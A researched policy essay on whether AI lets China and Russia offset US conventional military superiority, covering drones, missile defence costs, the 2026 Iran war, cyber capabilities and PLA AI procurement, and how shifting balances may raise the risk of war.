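# AI, US Military Superiority and the Risk of War

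## The argument and the terms it uses

Since the Gulf War of 1991 the United States has had the strongest conventional (that is, non-nuclear) armed forces in the world. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now changing how armed forces find targets, steer weapons and plan operations. Defence officials and scholars of international relations disagree about whether it will end the US lead, and also about whether the end of that lead would bring more wars. China and Russia are the rivals they mostly have in mind. The pessimistic view rests on four claims:

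1. US military superiority has discouraged war between the major powers.
2. AI lets rivals such as China and Russia offset that superiority, which means cancelling it by other means, without matching US forces weapon for weapon.
3. War becomes more likely when the military balance is shifting or unclear. The military balance is how the forces of two sides compare, judged by how a war between them would probably go.
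4. Nobody can forecast the pace of AI research well, so nobody knows how large the shift will be or when it will come.

Different parts of the argument come from different sources. The belief that superiority deters is official US doctrine. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) lists "Strength is the best deterrent" among its principles. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that the United States will not have the long lead over rivals in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. Much of the rest comes from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), in which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that planes and missiles are easy to count but AI is not, and that current measurements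 of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could therefore go to war with each expecting to win.

Some of the claims could be true even if others are false. Even if US superiority never did much to keep the peace, losing it could be dangerous, because the shift from one military balance to another may cause a war even if both balances are safe. The difficulty of forecasting AI makes the balance harder to judge, which adds to the worry, but it should equally lower anyone's confidence that AI will favour China or Russia in particular.

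One objection to the argument is that AI widens the US lead, since the country with the best sensors and networks has the most to gain from adding AI to them. Another is that parity between major powers is no more dangerous than the superiority of one of them. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded US forces in the Pacific, doubts that China has a military edge at all, and his essay in the same issue of Foreign Affairs, *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), is titled "The Mirage of China's Military Edge". US strategy papers give some support to the view that parity is safe enough, but US policy has not chosen between parity and superiority. The White House document that praises strength also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" and promises to maintain balances of power. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy, described in Military.com's *Department of War Releases National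 Defense Strategy* (2026), likewise aims at a balance of power in the Indo-Pacific that would allow "a decent peace". Yet on Taiwan, as DefenseScoop reported, the White House wants to deter a conflict "ideally by preserving military overmatch", the Pentagon's word for superiority.

Three sections cover the claim that AI lets rivals offset US strength: "How AI can help a weaker military against a stronger one", "What China and Russia are building, and what holds them back" and "Whether AI is strengthening the US lead instead". "Whether superiority or parity makes war less likely" covers the claim that superiority discourages war. Three more cover the dangers of a shifting or unclear balance: "How an expected shift in power can lead to war", "Misjudged strength and faster decisions in a crisis" and "Whether nuclear deterrence survives AI". The last two, "How fast AI is advancing, and how well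 this has been forecast" and "What the uncertain pace does to strategic forecasts and plans", cover forecasting.

### What US superiority consists of

US military superiority is the ability of US forces, since about 1991, to defeat any other state's conventional forces with acceptable losses. It has never depended mainly on numbers. A guided bomb is of little use against a tank unless somebody finds the tank, passes its position to an aircraft before the tank moves, and gets the aircraft within range. US planners call this arrangement a battle network. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, and his former aide Greg Grant describe its parts in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). Sensors watch the battlefield, and a command system interprets what they detect and issues orders. Missiles, aircraft and electronic jammers carry out the orders, and a supply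 and repair system keeps the rest working under fire.

For a long time only the United States could afford all of this, Grant told Manea (2025) in *Interview with Greg Grant*. It had the satellites, stealth aircraft and satellite-guided weapons, and the carriers to bring them across oceans. It also had, and still has, the hundreds of tanker aircraft its bombers need to keep up a campaign on the far side of the world.

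Iraq faced this force in 1991. US and allied aircraft bombed Iraqi troops for five weeks, and the ground war that followed lasted 100 hours. Only 8 per cent of the conventional weapons that US forces used were guided, but, on Work and Grant's account, armies everywhere drew the lesson at once. The victory also depended on months of build-up at bases in Saudi Arabia, which Iraq was in no position to disrupt. Ylli Bajraktari, another of Work's former staff, says in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea 2025) that the American way of war came to assume such a sanctuary, along with control of the air, the sea, space and the radio spectrum. The Pentagon's 2018 *National Defense Strategy* said that the United States had enjoyed "uncontested or dominant superiority in every operating domain" for decades, but that every domain was now contested.

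Superiority in this sense has been tested less than it may seem. At the event summarised in Brookings' *Technology and the Third Offset Foster Innovation*, Work himself pointed out that the United States had enjoyed its advantage over small regional powers. Nobody has fought a large state with a modern battle network of its own, so the outcome of such a war can only be estimated. The estimate is least favourable to the United States close to the rival's territory, where US forces fight what Grant calls an "away game". In a war over Taiwan, they would have to cross the Pacific and operate from a few airfields and ports, all within range of Chinese missiles. Military writers use the phrase "anti-access/area denial" for the forces that China and Russia have built to keep an opponent out in this way.

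The 2026 war with Iran showed how much a weaker state can still do. According to Scharre, US forces controlled the skies and made more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran nonetheless launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft, and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz. The United States did not achieve its objectives. This is suggestive but incomplete evidence for the argument, because the figures measure what many cheap missiles and drones can do and do not isolate any contribution from AI.

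### Three offsets

Hasik (2018) defines an offset strategy as a deliberate attempt to reduce or balance an adversary's known advantages with asymmetric alternatives. The United States has tried this three times, and the first two times it had fewer troops than its adversary.

In 1953 President Eisenhower faced a Soviet army that heavily outnumbered the forces of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in Europe. Work recounts this history in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (2015), the transcript of a Washington forum. By Eisenhower's estimate, the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Europe was still rebuilding and he wanted to balance the budget, so he cut manpower and relied on nuclear weapons, including low-yield warheads on rockets and artillery shells for battlefield use. The policy saved money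 and, in Work's judgement, deterred the Soviet Union. It lasted until the Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal as powerful as the American one. By the 1970s a threat to use nuclear weapons early in a European war was no longer believable, because the Soviet Union would have replied with its own. The Soviet Union had also modernised its tanks, aircraft and air defences.

The next answer was conventional weapons that would almost never miss, which a Pentagon research programme that began in 1973 recommended. Soviet plans depended on waves of armoured forces arriving from far behind the front, and the new weapons were meant to destroy the later waves before they reached it. In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, told its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to combine the technologies in a project called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar scanned deep into enemy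 territory, a ground station turned its data into targets, and missiles released guided submunitions, small bomblets that home in on armour. A successful demonstration in 1982 alarmed Soviet planners, who concluded that such weapons could achieve the same results as tactical nuclear ones. Stealth aircraft and satellite reconnaissance were part of the same effort. The Cold War ended without these weapons being used against the Soviet army, and they were tested in war against Iraq instead.

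By 2014 that advantage was shrinking. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), Work said that two "pacing competitors", China and Russia, had very nearly reached parity in battle networks and could fire guided weapons as far as US forces could. They had also spent heavily on ways to break the American network through cyberattack, jamming and attacks on satellites. CNAS considers China's military build-up since the 1990s an offset strategy of its own. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for new technologies, including robotics, autonomous systems and big data, to keep the United States ahead (*Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge*, Japan Times, 2014). This became the "third offset". Its central assumption, which came from the Pentagon's scientific advisers, was that AI and autonomous machines would make a battle network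 so much faster and more effective that rivals with similar missiles and sensors would fall behind again.

US planners thus first took up AI as a way to restore lost military superiority, some years before it came to be seen as a possible cause of the loss. They did not expect the restored lead to last. Four days after Hagel's announcement, Work warned that rivals would quickly steal or duplicate the results, according to Breaking Defense's *Adversaries Will Copy ‘Offset Strategy’ Quickly*. He said the precision offset had lasted four decades and its successor would probably not last as long. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, added that the agency could no longer count on a technological lead of 10, 20 or perhaps 30 years, as it once could.

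Their main reason was where the technology came from. Military laboratories had produced the nuclear and precision weapons, but private companies were developing robotics, advanced computing and AI for commercial customers worldwide. "And so all competitors are going to have access to it," Work said in a 2016 talk that Military.com covered in *Pentagon Wants Artificial Intelligence to Defeat Enemy Networks* (2016). He foresaw a world of "fast-followers" in which no advantage would last. The United States also faced several opponents, from North Korea to China, and a technology that worked against one might not work against another. Work and his colleagues therefore planned to keep renewing the strategy, with some technologies ready in about five years and others for the 2020s and 2030s.

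Work was promoting a programme and defending a shrinking budget, which is a reason to discount his alarm about the eroding US edge. His prediction about copying deserves more weight, because it made the programme look less attractive. But that prediction does not show that rivals gain more from AI than the United States does, because fast copying would shorten any country's lead, including China's.

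### Strategic stability, preventive war and pre-emptive attack

In Cold War nuclear strategy, strategic stability concerned whether either side in a crisis would feel that it had to fire first or lose its weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) applies the term more broadly, to states that see a stable balance between them and so feel no need to start or escalate a war unless they deliberately choose one. For example, if two nuclear powers each have missile submarines that the other cannot find, leaders who receive a doubtful warning of attack can wait, because they will still be able to retaliate later.

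Stability of this kind does not rule out war or require equality. A dominant state and a weak one may have a stable relationship, and so may two equals, so the definition does not settle whether the loss of US superiority would do harm. Work used the term in a more partisan way. He described "comprehensive strategic stability" to Eliason as a condition in which major war is unlikely, and he sought it through a US military that would win any conventional fight.

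A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. Many historians think Germany's choices in July 1914 were partly preventive, because its generals expected Russia to complete a great rearmament by about 1917 and preferred to fight before then. A pre-emptive attack is one that a state launches because it thinks the other side is about to strike. For example, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing in Sinai. Whether Egypt meant to attack is still disputed, but the definition depends on what the attacker believed. Politicians often blur the distinction, as when the Bush administration defended its 2003 invasion of Iraq as pre-emption, although no Iraqi attack was imminent.

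The difference between preventive war and pre-emption matters for AI because the temptation to do each has a different cause. Fear of a long-term trend can lead to preventive war even when there is no crisis. The bargaining model of war, which treats fighting as a failure to reach a deal that both sides would prefer, explains why promises may not calm that fear. Pre-emption happens only in a crisis, and it becomes more tempting when weapons are fast and striking first brings a large advantage.

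### A gradual version and a sudden one

People who worry about AI and the balance of power often have different technologies in mind. In one version of this worry, applied AI reduces the US military advantage over years. Software picks out targets in drone video, guides a cheap drone through jamming or sorts intelligence for a commander, and each use makes US ships, bases and aircraft a little easier to find and hit. Scharre's warning about drones is of this kind. Horowitz also discusses only algorithms that perform a specific task.

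The sudden version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to design better AI systems, which then design still better ones, and progress accelerates rapidly. The state that gets there first might gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist or deter it. Some analysts fear that it could disarm a nuclear power by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence without gaps. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

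In the gradual version of the argument, the weaker military gains on the stronger one. A sudden advantage from superintelligence could go to either, and if the United States looked likely to win it, China would have a motive for preventive war. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that anyone would act on this motive: leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike on data centres might not end a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. They still do not rule out preventive war, and point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than tolerate a shift in the balance of power.

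The gradual version is easier to check because wars in Ukraine and Iran already provide evidence about cheap drones and missiles. There is no comparable evidence that AGI would give a country a decisive advantage, and the case for it depends much more on forecasts. Taiwan matters to both versions. A war there would require the United States to fight far from home against China's missiles, and Taiwan's factories make a large share of the advanced chips needed for a race to AGI.

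## How AI can help a weaker military against a stronger one

A state that cannot match US forces can still try to inflict more losses than the US will accept, or keep US forces too far away to be effective. AI could help it make cheap drones more accurate, find US bases, ships and aircraft, attack the networks and headquarters that direct US forces, and plan faster with less experienced staffs. The evidence is best for drones and missiles, because Ukraine and Iran have both used them against stronger opponents. The evidence on staff planning comes from studies rather than wars.

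*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines how AI could affect four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The researchers are at RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. They expect AI to favour quantity and hiding, and perhaps eventually cyber defence, and to leave command much as it is. These changes would not necessarily favour the weaker side, because a rich country can also build in quantity and deploy decoys, and the researchers urge the US military to do so. They call their assessment preliminary, and it relies on combat models, cost estimates and historical cases.

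### Cheap drones in large numbers

A weaker military can use drones on a large scale without special technology, though it needs factories, parts and trained operators. Small military drones grew out of the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. According to Scharre (2026), Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Drones now cause most Russian casualties, and constant drone surveillance of the front makes it hard for either side to mass its forces.

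Ukraine and Russia achieved much of this without AI. After visiting Ukraine in 2024, Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, said that human pilots steered most of the drones on both sides, and that these drones depended completely on the radio link to the pilot. Jamming that link is the cheapest defence, and AI helps drones to get past it. The technique is known as terminal guidance, and it works in four steps:

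1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio, watching the picture from its camera.
2. When the target comes into view, the pilot marks it on the screen, and software on the drone stores what it looks like.
3. The drone comes within range of a jammer near the target, which drowns out the pilot's signal.
4. The software searches each new camera frame for the stored image and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. The drone flies the last several hundred metres alone.

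Scharre reports that many Ukrainian drones now have this feature, but he gives no hit rates with and without it, so his essay does not show how much it helps. The drone can still miss if smoke or trees hide the target. A defender can also jam from further away, before the pilot has seen a target to mark, or use guns, nets and interceptor drones. Both armies also fly drones that avoid radio jamming without AI, by receiving the pilot's commands through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them.

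A human still chooses the target in all of these cases. Scharre expects later drones to search wide areas, attack what they find, and coordinate in swarms of thousands. A small army would then no longer need a pilot for each drone, a requirement that limits how many it can fly at once.

The RAND researchers use the Lanchester square law, an old model of attrition, to show why numbers matter so much. The model assumes that every machine can fire at every enemy machine. A larger force then does more damage each minute and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. These two effects multiply, so a force's strength equals the quality of each machine times the square of the number of machines.

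ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes researchers' example of a battle in which 300 excellent fighters, able to kill nine opponents for every loss, meet 950 simpler drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and about 304 of them survive (the square root of the difference). A side whose machines are nine times worse needs three times as many, since three is the square root of nine. The researchers took the nine-to-one ratio from Germany's Me 262 jet and the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and think it is about as large an edge as anyone could hold over a capable opponent. They estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, a side that needed three times as many aircraft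 would still spend less.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft. If they meet one at a time instead, a side's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. The fighters then have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against the drones' 950, and win easily. A force with longer-range sensors and missiles would try to fight this way, shooting down drones before they could all engage. Cheap drones also tend to have short ranges, so they help most the side that fights near home. In a war over Taiwan, that would be China and Taiwan, while US forces would have to bring their own drones across the Pacific or store them nearby.

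### What it costs to stop a drone

Large numbers of drones also strain the defender's budget and interceptor stocks. Analysts measure the strain with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping a weapon divided by the cost of the weapon. Iran's Shahed, a propeller-driven one-way attack drone, costs about $35,000, though Scharre cites some recent estimates of only $7,000. A Patriot, the main US ground-based air defence missile, costs about $4 million. The Coyote and the Merops are cheaper interceptors made to shoot down drones.

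| Interceptor | Price | Ratio if a Shahed costs $35,000 | Ratio if a Shahed costs $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 to 1 | 571 to 1 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.43 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

A Merops interceptor costs less than half as much as the more expensive Shahed. It costs twice as much as the cheaper one, but a rich country can afford that. These figures are for one interceptor per drone, and firing two would double the defender's cost.

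The Patriot figures describe the worst case, because US forces probably did not shoot down most Iranian drones with Patriots. Tom Karako, a missile-defence analyst, told DefenseScoop (2026) that he suspected Coyote and Merops had done "the lion's share of the drone killing". The US military has not published a breakdown by weapon. Its aircraft also fired air-to-air missiles at drones. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that stocks of some of these missiles were running low, but a Pentagon spokesman called most of the newspaper's information inaccurate, according to TASS's *White House dismisses NYT report of weapons shortages*.

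The ratio also leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. If a drone has a one-in-ten chance of destroying a $300 million aircraft, letting it through would cost $30 million on average, so even a $4 million missile would be worth firing. The more serious problem is supply. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States began the war with 2,330 of its newest Patriot missiles, enough to fire one at just over half of Iran's 4,400 drones.

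AI does little to explain these numbers. A Shahed can use a simple autopilot and satellite navigation to fly to coordinates entered before launch, and it is cheap because its parts are simple. Better image recognition could make such drones harder to jam, but it could also guide cheap interceptors towards them.

### Finding and hitting bases, ships and aircraft

An attacker needs only coordinates to hit an air base, because the base does not move. Ships, aircraft and mobile launchers are harder to hit, and require a battle network that can find them and guide weapons to them. AI could let a state with fewer sensors and analysts than the United States build a network that works well enough. Software can sort through satellite images faster than people can, and it can steer a weapon that has lost its satellite signal. Ukraine already makes drones that fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation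 by matching what their cameras see to stored satellite images.

Ukraine has also shown that a weak navy can drive back a much stronger one. According to Scharre, Ukrainian drone boats and anti-ship missiles sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years and damaged dozens more. A drone boat costs about $300,000, while the warships it can cripple cost hundreds of millions. However, Ukrainian crews steered the boats remotely, so the campaign is better evidence for the value of cheap uncrewed weapons than for the value of AI.

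The same is true of Iran's attacks on US bases in 2026. The war began on 28 February and paused with a ceasefire in April, but strikes resumed within weeks. ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, counted more than 115 strikes through August that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment. Iran first hit radars that warn of incoming missiles, then aircraft hangars, warehouses and troop housing. Within two days it had hit radar sites in Kuwait, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, according to International Business Times' *Iran Hit US Radars First, Then Hangars and Troop Housing*. The radar in Jordan was one of only 13 of its type in the US Army, and each costs about half a billion dollars.

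The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged by early October, but 49 of them were uncrewed, including at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, which are large, slow drones. Friendly fire destroyed three F-15E fighters, and US forces destroyed six of their own aircraft during rescue operations. Iranian strikes on bases damaged 15 aircraft, including eight F-15s that soon returned to service. The most costly of the others were five tankers and an E-3, a flying radar and command post. The United States has few E-3s left, and their replacement is years away.

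Analysts differ on how much this harmed the US campaign. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged in July that the air defences had been largely successful and that the attacks had not diminished US operations. But two regional officials told the Associated Press that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Persian Gulf. *Iranian strikes damaged 228 US military sites in Middle East* (Gungor, 2026) reports a Washington Post finding that damage in Bahrain had forced the US Fifth Fleet to move its headquarters to Florida. These findings are compatible, because a force can keep bombing while it loses the use of nearby bases. The loss would matter more in a longer war against a stronger opponent.

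Little of Iran's success required AI. Ballistic missiles and drones with ordinary autopilots can reach fixed targets, such as radars and hangars, whose coordinates are known. The Washington Post reported that the E-3 had repeatedly been parked on the same unprotected taxiway. A satellite Iran bought from China in 2024 helped it locate US targets, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Israel National News' *Revealed*. Iran also learned to evade US defences as the war went on, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran adapted attacks on US bases in Middle East*. Iran may have used software to sort its satellite images, but the known facts can be explained without it. The best-documented use of AI in the war was American. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how it helped US planners choose and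 prioritise targets.

The United States also used up many of its interceptors against Iran's missiles. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that CSIS analysts estimated in late July that the country had 759 to 827 Patriots left, about a third of its pre-war stock. It also had 234 to 278 of its 452 pre-war interceptors for THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles near the edge of the atmosphere, so it had used 38 to 48 per cent of them. These estimates are uncertain. In December the New York Times reported that US forces had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had fewer than 1,700 left, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026). Those figures imply a larger starting stock than the CSIS estimates do, possibly because they include older versions of the missile. The White House denies that there is a shortage.

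Patriot and THAAD mainly defended against ballistic missiles, for which CSIS sees no good alternative, so a cheap drone interceptor would not solve the shortage. The shortage also predates the war. Two months before the fighting began, General Randy George, then the army's chief of staff, warned that stocks would stay critically low until 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. Officials blamed transfers to Ukraine, the defence of Israel and slow production. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that returning to pre-war levels will take three years or more. Until then, US bases within range of China would have fewer missiles to protect them, whatever happens in AI.

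The main defences against accurate strikes are to spread forces out, shelter them and hide them. The RAND researchers think AI will help the hider more than the finder. They imagine software that would direct a deception campaign by sending out decoys, generating false radio traffic and moving real units while no satellite is overhead. If an attacker cannot tell 10 real launchers from 90 decoys, only one in ten of its missiles will be aimed at a real one. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) had already argued that misdirection technologies were beating detection technologies. This is not independent support, because Edward Geist also co-authored the 2026 RAND study.

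RAND expects hiding to work partly because combining the readings of many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This barrier is weaker than it sounds, because a commander needs only a good guess often enough. A better reason is that decoys are cheap and software cannot recover what the sensors never recorded. But an airfield cannot be hidden, so deception protects a carrier at sea better than it protects the few runways from which US aircraft would defend Taiwan. Deception would also protect China's mobile missile launchers from US aircraft.

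### Attacks on networks and command

A weaker opponent can also attack the US battle network by jamming it, exploiting flaws in US software or firing missiles at headquarters. AI helps most with attacks on software, because it can find flaws and write code to exploit them, which used to take rare and expensive experts. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed the release of new models for fear that attackers would use them. But such tools spread quickly. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only three months behind the best models overall. According to Scharre, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the most advanced cyber capabilities at the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months.

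The RAND researchers nevertheless think that AI could come to favour the defender. An attacker today needs to find one flaw among millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect all of them. If AI helps programmers remove most flaws before release, the attacker has much less to find. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers also warn that security software that uses AI becomes a target itself, and an intruder who controls it could reach the whole network.

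The weaker side's best opportunity would come when it has the AI tools and US forces have not yet finished repairing their software. New code may become much safer, but armed forces keep ships, aircraft and command systems for decades, and an attacker with a new AI tool may be able to act before their old software is repaired. Anthropic has therefore given some technology companies early access to its Mythos model so that they can find and fix flaws first. Scharre thinks that measures like this, together with limits on copying US models, could extend a three-month lead to 18 months.

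Missiles can also disrupt command, though more crudely. Israel National News, citing CNN, reported that Iran twice hit the centre at Al Udeid in Qatar from which the US Air Force manages its operations across 21 countries. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* warns that China plans to combine long-range strikes with cyberattacks and jamming to disrupt US decision-making, and that large central staffs are easy to disrupt.

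Smaller headquarters in more places would be harder to destroy. They also suit the way the RAND researchers expect command to work. The researchers doubt that AI will lead to a single machine that directs everything, or to swarms that decide everything for themselves. Because front-line units and headquarters will each still know things the other does not, the researchers expect armies to keep "mission command", in which senior officers set the aim and local commanders choose how to reach it. US forces already teach this method, so a military that expects its officers to wait for orders may have more to change.

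### Faster planning by less experienced staffs

A military staff collects reports, works out what the enemy is doing, prepares options for the commander and turns the chosen one into orders. Good staff officers take many years to train, and US officers have had more practice in large operations than any others. AI could reduce the value of that experience. CSIS says that AI can now merge intelligence, refine threat assessments and recommend actions, cutting decision time from days to minutes. Its full report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), compared several staff designs and found that smaller ones built around AI consistently produced more workable options faster than large traditional ones. A country with few experienced officers could then plan at closer to the US pace, and US commanders would have less time to react.

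The comparison measured options and speed, though, not battles won. CSIS also concluded that the new staffs need much more computing capacity and officers who can check the software's recommendations and take over when the network fails. A weaker military is likely to be short of both. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study, that AI does more than speed up the old process, because machines take over much of the work of collecting, connecting and interpreting information. Officers then have to judge a picture they did not put together. The advantage goes to forces whose systems show how uncertain that picture is and encourage people to question it. An inexperienced staff is the least likely to notice that a well-written plan is wrong.

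Access to AI software may not be the deciding factor. Scharre cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the technology of opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 differed on average by less than three years. How well each side used its weapons mattered more. Britain developed the first aircraft carriers but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. A weaker state could gain an advantage by reorganising its staffs around AI sooner than the United States, but probably not by only buying the software.

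The stronger side can also attack the planning software by cutting its communications or feeding it false reports. A military that adopted AI because it lacked trained officers would then be the least able to plan without it.

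## What China and Russia are building, and what holds them back

China's military hopes software can make up for its officers' inexperience. It last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, and few of its serving commanders have seen combat. Russia's army has recent combat experience and has used drones on a vast scale in Ukraine, but the country trains few advanced AI models and cannot make the chips they need. The two countries therefore threaten different parts of US military strength.

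### China's offset strategy before AI

China set out to offset US strength long before it took an interest in AI. In 1993, two years after the Gulf War, President Jiang Zemin told China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". Planners expected such wars to be short, intense and limited in aims, with guided weapons deciding the outcome early.

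Two episodes then showed Chinese leaders how far their military lagged behind that of the United States. In 1996 China fired test missiles into the sea around Taiwan, and the United States sent two carrier groups, which the PLA could not track. In 1999 US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington blamed wrong coordinates, but Chinese officials did not believe the US military's network could make such a mistake. Chinese defence spending rose by at least 620 per cent in real terms between 1996 and 2015.

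Robert Work and Greg Grant, in their 2019 study for CNAS, interpreted this build-up as a plan in three phases. China would compete from a position of inferiority until it reached rough parity in guided weapons and battle networks, which might be enough to deter US forces from intervening near its coast. Later it would gain outright superiority and push US forces back across the western Pacific. Work and Grant identified five lines of effort, which Work explained further in *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), an interview with the journal Strategic Studies Quarterly:

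1. Copy US technology. Hackers steal designs, and civilian firms share their technology with the armed forces. Stolen data shortens research and the building of prototypes, which Work thought was why new Chinese weapons kept appearing sooner than US officials expected.
2. Cripple the opponent's battle network by attacking its sensors, communications and headquarters.
3. Strike first, and from further away. China invested in ballistic missiles because they are easier to build and maintain than a first-class air force. They are also hard to shoot down, and crews can launch them with little warning.
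4. Keep some weapons secret. China displays some, such as the DF-21 anti-ship missile with its range of over 800 miles, to discourage US intervention. It hides others, known as "assassin's mace" weapons, so that they will come as a surprise in war.
5. Lead the world in AI, and use that lead to gain military superiority.

Only the last of these depends on AI. Chinese missiles would still threaten US ships and airfields in the western Pacific if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

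The plan is an American reconstruction. Work and Grant inferred it largely from what China had bought and built, and they acknowledged that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way. A government without such a plan that bought the most useful weapons it could afford might have left a similar record. In October 2018 Work also thought that China had already caught up with the United States in computer vision, machine learning and language processing, and he expected it to try to move ahead by 2025, but China's best models still trail the best American ones. Work advised planners to "always assume you are losing the race", and people who follow that advice will issue warnings whether or not the rival is ahead.

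### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation equips forces with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. "Informatization" connects them through networks and data. "Intelligentization" adds AI and autonomous machines, and Xi Jinping called for faster progress on it in 2017. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces, described it as a rare chance to overtake competitors. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) points out that the People's Liberation Army has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and keeps its definitions deliberately vague.

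The Pentagon regards "system destruction warfare" as probably the main theory behind China's way of war. A force that follows it attacks the points through which the enemy's information passes, rather than trying to sink every ship or destroy every tank.

Suppose a US aircraft relies on its battle network to find a Chinese warship it has been sent to sink. Chinese forces could shoot down a radar plane with a long-range missile, jam a satellite link, corrupt the software or bombard a headquarters. Any one of these might be enough to keep the crew from knowing where to fire, even if their aircraft was undamaged. Work said that Chinese electronic warfare already covered every node and link in the US network.

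In a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", AI software helps find weak points in the enemy's system and direct strikes against them. A human staff might take days to work out which relay station or data centre matters most, and by then the enemy could have moved or replaced it.

Work said that Chinese networks were vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as American ones, and that US planners spent a lot of time preparing to exploit this. As the PLA relies more on networks and AI, it stands to lose more when an opponent attacks them.

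### What the PLA is trying to buy

The best public evidence of what the PLA wants from AI is its own requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick the documents from a larger collection, translated them with a model, then read a large subset, checking the translations against the Chinese. The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

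Many of the requests are aimed at US advantages, such as those at sea. US submarines are quieter than Chinese ones and could do great damage to an invasion fleet bound for Taiwan. To find a submarine, a navy has to know what the sea sounds like without one, so PLA units asked for data and models covering normal underwater noise, salinity and temperature. Temperature matters because layers of warm and cold water bend sound and create places to hide. The units also asked for software that recognises submarines from faint sonar returns, and for more accurate homing torpedoes. On the surface, they wanted to combine readings from several kinds of sensor to track ships continuously.

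PLA units also requested algorithms that calculate a satellite's orbit, estimate which way it is facing and predict what equipment it carries. They asked for tools to detect and jam satellite communications as well. US forces depend on satellites more than most militaries because they fight far from home.

The requests for decision-support systems ranged from software that would predict social unrest from news and social media to a system that would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. One unit wanted a library of faked video and audio in at least ten languages. Others wanted software to translate Ukrainian texts quickly, which suggests that the PLA is trying to learn from the war in Ukraine.

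These documents show what the PLA wants, but the researchers could not tell which requests led to working systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so the researchers think much of this was experimentation, with low expectations for any single project. They found no requests for major weapons, but the collection would not include secret purchases. They also did not count requests by task, so their finding that the PLA emphasises US weaknesses depends on their own reading of the documents, though the large number of undersea projects makes it plausible.

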